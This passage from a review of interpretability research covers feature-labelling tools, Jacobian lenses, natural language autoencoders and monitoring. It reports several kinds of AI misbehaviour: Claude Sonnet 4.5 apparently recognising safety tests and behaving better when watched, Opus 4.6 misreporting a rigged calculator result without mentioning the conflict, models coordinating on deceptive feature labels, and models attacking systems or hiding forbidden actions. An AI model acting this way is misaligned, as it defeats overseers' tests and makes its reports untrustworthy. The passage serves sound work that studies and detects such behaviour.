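where Eₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k and Wₖ is the total weight of the group's phrases. Suppose each explainer writes two phrases. One group has a phrase from all three, another has a phrase from two of them, and the last phrase stands alone. The groups contribute 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so S is 2/3. Language models can of course agree on the same mistake, which is why DECODE also shows the three test scores for each description.

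The expert works through three stages. In the first, they compare examples of two similar features side by side to look for incoherent splitting. In the second, they judge whether a feature's descriptions fit its examples, and in the third, they identify what the poor descriptions missed. At each stage, the expert labels a few dozen items, and a classifier learns from them and labels the rest. DECODE first suggests typical items to label, then items the classifier labels with low confidence, and finally items that other classifiers label differently. Linked views show the examples, the descriptions, the classifier's confidence and how often its predictions change as the expert adds labels.

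The side-by-side view revealed a failure that scoring features one at a time could not show. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The descriptions were accurate, but the boundary between the two features made no sense.

Three experts each spent about two hours with DECODE. With their classifiers, they labelled 45 to 51 per cent of the features as well explained and another 43 to 46 per cent as noisy activation. Their totals for missed syntax varied widely, at 70, 1,187 and 820 features. The experts' own labels also included more noise than missed patterns, which supports the finding that the SAE causes more problems than the explainers. But some features that look noisy, like the neuron that promotes "John", may have a clear effect on the output, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge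 that these might need a separate category.

To test the labels, one developer labelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing the experts' answers. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' answers with these labels using macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each category, weights every category equally, and has a maximum of 1. A simple rule using scores and thresholds got 0.36, individual experts with their classifiers got between 0.37 and 0.41, and all three experts together got 0.62.

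That improvement comes mostly from human labour. At least one expert had labelled each of the 233 features by hand, so no automatic labels contributed to the figure of 0.62, although classifiers supplied more than 98 per cent of the labels for the full set. The experts' hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifiers' labels between 0.23 and 0.29. The test was difficult for the classifiers because DECODE deliberately sends ambiguous features to people. Even so, the scores give little reason to trust an automatic label for any particular feature. The clearest benefit was in recognising noise. The simple rule found 10 per cent of the noisy features and labelled most of the noisy features well explained, while the experts found between 67 and 87 per cent.

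The sessions also showed how a display can influence its user. One expert read the groups of phrases before the examples. For a feature with the phrase "missing", this expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert later noticed wordings such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same happened with two more features. The other two experts looked at the examples first and made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools require users to view the examples before the descriptions.

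### The Jacobian lens

A feature's description is the same on every prompt, but a researcher investigating one answer wants to know what the model's internal state contained at a particular moment. Some newer methods translate that state directly into words.

The logit lens, which PatchLens uses, treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final state. This can fail because later layers still transform it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, accounts for the average effect of those layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize".

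*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* lists the operations in order: the Jacobian, the model's final normalisation, and the conversion to words. In symbols,

scores = U · norm(J · h)

where h is the state at the chosen layer, U turns a final state into a score for each token, and J is the averaged Jacobian, which converts h into an estimate of the final state. The output is a ranked list of tokens for each position and layer.

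Suppose the final state produces "Rome" when it points along (0, 1), and a middle layer stores the same idea along (1, 0). The logit lens gives "Rome" a score of 0 at that layer because the two directions are at right angles. If later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), J does the same, and "Rome" appears at the top of the list. Averaging can also hide effects. If a direction makes "Rome" more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, the effects cancel and the lens that uses J does not show them.

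The J++ lens, an October 2026 extension by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, groups each layer's activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. The result is still one table per layer, so a display made for the J-lens can use it without other changes.

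Researchers validate a lens by checking whether it finds a step that a model needs but does not write down, as with "Texas" in the prompt about Dallas. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found such steps more reliably with the J++ lens than with the original. An intervention is stronger evidence, because a word may be readable from an activation without the model using it. *Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens* applies the lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model did badly on yes/no questions about what a picture contained but almost perfectly when it had to choose between two objects. The relevant knowledge could be read with the lens and edited, which suggests that the question format caused the errors.

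Neuronpedia has an interactive demonstration of the J++ lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains many related lenses, with interactive figures in the website version. Such demonstrations let readers look beyond an author's chosen examples, but they don't replace a systematic test. They also bring back the problem of scale, because a 1,000-token text in a 60-layer model produces 60,000 lists of words, and someone still has to decide which positions and layers to show.

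### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single tokens can't easily express an idea such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that writes short paragraphs instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

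L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector and E is the average over many activations and texts. The team measures the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²], where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

That formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the team first trained both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

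The team also tested whether the texts describe something the model uses. At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, the NLA text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, rebuilt vectors from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model ended the couplet with the new rhyme. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

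An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts produced by an NLA described the user as a native speaker of that language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

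However, many details in NLA texts are false. One text for the poem about the carrot quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. Claims about general themes are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true than those that do not. Removing a true claim from a text usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. The team could check these claims against the prompt, but nobody can check a claim about a model's suspicions that way.

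For suspicions of being tested, the team therefore checked whether the NLA's results changed as expected. The texts mentioned a test more often on safety evaluations than in ordinary use, more often when the researchers strengthened a direction associated with being tested, and usually less often when they made the prompts more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26 per cent on a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent in real conversations.

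These percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how often the model suspects a test. The team read texts for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any of the texts mentioned a test. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per token would lead them to count about 5 per cent of responses by mistake. The method can also miss real cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA found fewer suspicions than the model had stated openly, because the 50 tokens seldom included the relevant sentence.

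Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their cases as annotated transcripts in which the reader clicks on a token to see the text the NLA wrote for it. They also released NLAs for several open models, with an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia. One paragraph is easy to read, but an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation takes too much compute. False paragraphs are as fluent as true ones, so a display that marked recurring claims and compared them with the prompt would help readers judge what to believe.

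### What agents can do and what people still have to decide

AI agents can now carry out whole investigations as well as label features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its answers. The agent had to find the purpose behind dozens of the model's resulting habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, it succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one. SAE features showed individual habits but not what connected them.

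In a run like this, nobody browses a map or opens a dashboard. An agent can repeat the work on thousands of units, and Cammarata argues for experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations of neurons. Agents will probably take over much of the routine searching that earlier tools supported.

The same study shows why people are still needed. Even the best agents without access to training data failed at least 85 per cent of the time. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the planted documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. A person could make the same assumption, but a view of which data an agent had searched would at least show what it had left out.

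People also decided what counted as success. Two members of the team graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted an AI grader's instructions until it agreed with them, then used it for every run. They also hand-graded 186 of the NLA texts about being tested and found 97 per cent agreement with the automatic grader. Researchers use small samples like these to calibrate and check many automatic judgements, so it matters how they choose them. An expert who used DECODE suggested that the tool should also show a random sample of the labels the classifier was confident about. Without one, people might never see the classifier's confident errors.

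More worryingly, Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels for features. If the model that writes a description, the model that scores it and the agent that uses it share a fault, their agreement is weak evidence that the description is correct. Outside evidence can come from the passages themselves, an intervention on the network or a search of the training data, and people need a way to inspect it.

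### From reverse engineering to monitoring and investigation

The aims of the research have changed too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks.

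Their main example was a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

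The DeepMind team also regretted how it had studied SAEs in 2024. It had mostly measured how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, and had learned little about what SAEs were good for. Practical tests taught it more. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Visualisations of features need practical tests too, because an attractive, well-organised map is not evidence that anyone can do something useful with it.

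One commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its eventual uses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues allow for exploration and don't want ambitious work to stop, but they want researchers to test regularly whether it is making progress.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team used to aim mainly to explain a network's mechanisms fully in terms of understandable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the growth of unwritten reasoning in Claude models and OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites the need to explain clearly to the public why models have attacked real systems or tried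 to hide forbidden actions. Basic science remains part of the team's programme.

Monitoring involves large numbers of conversations and few real problems. If a monitor checks 100,000 conversations, 50 of which contain a problem, and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones. This suggests that a reviewer needs a ranked list, the passage that triggered each alarm, and a random sample of conversations that triggered none. A map of every feature in the model would probably be of little use.

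An investigation of a single incident needs a view organised by time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plotted how often the NLA texts mentioned each language over the course of five conversations. The line for the language the model eventually used rose well before the model switched to it, while the lines for the other languages, which serve as a control, stayed near zero.

Investigators also need to compare evidence from several methods. In another case, testers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph showed features for numbers ending in 91 on the original question. The texts also mentioned deception, but only at the misreported result, not before it. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered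 the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A reader who saw only an excerpt could easily have inferred such a plan. A linked view could show the transcript, the NLA texts and the graph side by side, so that readers could see where they agree.

When an agent investigates a network, visualisations can also show the agent's own work. An agent may try hundreds of hypotheses and report only the one that fits, which is the problem of free exploration at a much larger scale. A record of every hypothesis, its test and the result would let a reviewer count the failed attempts and repeat the decisive experiment.
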